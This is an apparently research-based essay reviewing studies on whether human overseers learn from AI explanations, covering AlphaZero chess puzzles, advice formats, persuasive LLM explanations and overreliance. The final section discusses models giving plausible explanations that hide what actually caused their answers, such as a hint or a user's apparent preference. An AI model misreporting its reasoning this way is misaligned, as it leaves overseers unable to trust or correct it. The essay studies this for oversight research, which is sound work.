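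The grandmasters had all held world championship titles of some kind. The acknowledgements in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), list them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines of play, but without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

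| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

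The players were studying worked examples with the reasons left out, so they had to supply the reasons themselves, like Chi's physics students. But the study had no control group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so the gains could come partly from practice, or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that top players look for such moves anyway. They included a control when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from positions illustrating a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a similar control by studying random positions.

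The gain is also less certain than the reported figures suggest. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores changed by whole puzzles, that average and that split between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

Some players also had trouble using what they had seen. According to the earlier version of the paper, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. One grandmaster rejected the program's move because one reply seemed to let Black keep extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to space.

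A supervisor has to recognize a system's mistakes as well as its good ideas. This study couldn't measure whether participants recognized mistakes, because it treated AlphaZero's choice as the right answer. That is reasonable in chess, where game results show how strong the program is, but most advice has no comparable record to support it.

### When people learn from advice

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied how the form of advice affects learning. They showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up three times, first to test what participants already knew, then with advice, and finally without advice to test what they had learned. The advice came from a simulated AI that was always right, though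 participants were told only that it was right most of the time.

The researchers measured gains as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% correct to 75% would score 0.5. The table compares three kinds of advice, each tested in a separate experiment. The last column gives the same participants' gains when they learned only whether their answers were right.

| Advice | Participants | Gain while advised | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards with right-or-wrong feedback only |
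|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of advice helped people while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation clearly taught them anything. A replication with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both numbers) found the same result. Without a recommendation to follow, a person who reads that avocados are fatty has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion themselves.

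Answering first didn't help people learn from the recommendation, which surprised the researchers. Yet in the same experiment, people learned a lot (0.354) when they answered, found out whether they were right and then read an explanation of the same kind. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to an explanation presented as feedback, or to one they attribute to a human expert. Knowing the correct answer may also have helped people decide which explanations to believe. If so, this is a problem for people supervising a model beyond human skill, because they get the model's opinion but often can't find out whether it is correct.

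These were low-stakes questions, and the tests came within minutes. The explanation-only screens also drew more attention to the explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from this design than others did (0.388 compared with 0.255), so it may not suit every overseer. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiments don't show what people would learn from a bad explanation.

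An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved participants' unaided decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. This resembles Siegler's finding that children learn more when they also explain why a tempting answer is wrong.

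### Better judgment or more trust

In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue that designers should treat AI explanations as learning material. They warn that an explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't. Recent experiments suggest that this happens often.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

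The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, including when it was wrong. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

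Other results are more mixed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered first and could then switch to the AI's answer. Among those who had experience with AI and read text explanations, 51.1% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, while 36.9% switched when the AI was wrong. They could only partly tell good advice from bad. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that novices making decisions about tutoring followed the AI more than experienced people did, which made them more accurate overall but worse at resisting the AI's errors. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

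Following a system that is usually right can therefore raise a person's score without improving their judgment. This is a serious weakness in an overseer. A person who always agrees with a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, but will catch none of its mistakes.

People may not notice when they aren't learning. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make students think. The 85 participants learned least from the ordinary chatbot but felt that they understood the material well. "Future-self explanations", a mode based on research about self-explanation, took more effort but brought students' sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding. Guided hints produced the most learning.

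### Writing an explanation before reading the model's

Research on students suggests that overseers would learn more from a model's explanation if they wrote their own before reading it and then compared the two, though this would take longer than only reading. In Cho and Jonassen's experiment, students learned most when they wrote their own explanation and then compared it with a supplied one.

Leppink's study of statistics students gives a reason to expect the opposite. The students who knew less learned more by reading a finished argument than by writing one. An overseer whose model is far ahead of them may be in the same position, and might do better to study the model's explanation first and then write their own for the next similar case.

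The closest test involved student programmers, whose work was well within human skill. Before seeing the AI's code for the next part of a program, students in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) described in their own words what that part should do. A language model commented on their descriptions. In other sessions, the same students simply received the AI's code with explanations.

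When students later had to complete similar programs without help, they scored 55.0% after describing the steps first and 57.6% after just receiving the code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Describing the steps took nearly twice as long, an average of 857 seconds compared with 471. In a third method, students saw the code first, predicted the values it would produce and explained what parts of it were for. They scored 64.3%, but that advantage could also be due to chance, and the method took 1,251 seconds.

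Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, studied whether people could learn to predict what a robot would do, a task closer to oversight. The 39 participants watched a simulated robot move around a small grid and had to infer, for instance, how far it would go to avoid mud. Some also explained their predictions before finding out whether they were right. Others explained and corrected wrong predictions.

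Neither kind of explaining had a statistically significant effect. Both groups that explained did slightly better a day later than immediately after training, while the control group did slightly worse, but only 30 people returned for the second test. Some explanations were very short or made no sense, so asking overseers to explain doesn't guarantee that they will think.

Just slowing people down doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three methods of making them think before accepting the advice failed to reduce its influence.

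None of these studies tested the procedure on work that the overseers couldn't have done themselves. Researchers could run that test with chess positions or formally checked proofs, where a program can supply the right answer after the experiment. One group would write an explanation before reading the model's, and another would spend the same time studying the model's explanation. Both would then look for planted errors in new solutions. The number of errors they caught, minus false alarms, would measure oversight better than how often they agreed with the model.

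### Explanations that don't describe the model's reasoning

The main objection to learning from a model's explanations is that they may not describe how the model reached its answers. Suppose a multiple-choice history question comes with a hint that the answer is B. The model answers B and gives a plausible argument for it, but would have answered C without the hint. An overseer who studies the argument doesn't learn that the hint caused the answer, and may trust the model on the next question for the wrong reason. Human experts also leave out much of what guides their decisions, but an interviewer can at least draw on experience of how people think.

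How much a false account of a model's reasoning matters depends on what the overseer wants to learn. A reader can check each step of a valid proof and learn mathematics from it, however the model found it. A false account does more damage when the overseer can't check the argument or needs to predict what the model will do in a new situation. If the model solves a hard problem without visible reasoning, overseers also have less to compare its explanation with.

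Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, offer a partial answer. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a model's internal workings, and used experiments on that model to find the right answers:

- **What does an internal signal represent?** If a signal is strong for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
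- **What would happen if part of the internal state changed?** The researchers replaced that part with one from a different input and recorded the new output.
- **Did a hint affect the answer?** They removed the hint and asked the question again.

For the first kind, the researchers tested descriptions of 1,550 signals left out of training. A language model scored each description from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference description. People agreed with 81.25% of a sample of 200 scores, which measures the accuracy of the grading rather than of the descriptions. The researchers also measured how well each description predicted when its signal would be strong.

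A copy of Llama 3.1-8B trained to explain the original model was generally better at it than other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to do as well as a method that looked up the most similar known signal and reused its description. On the questions about hints, a Qwen model was better overall than a Llama model, but each explained itself better than it explained the other. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own workings that training can bring out.

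Overseers can use this method to correct a model's explanation even when nobody knows the right answer to the original question. If a model claims that a hint made no difference to its answer, they can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. However, each test covers only a narrow claim about cause and effect. It could show that a model recommended a pension reform because the user seemed to favor it, but not whether the reform would work. The reference descriptions also came from automated methods that can make mistakes, and a model trained on those descriptions could learn the same mistakes.
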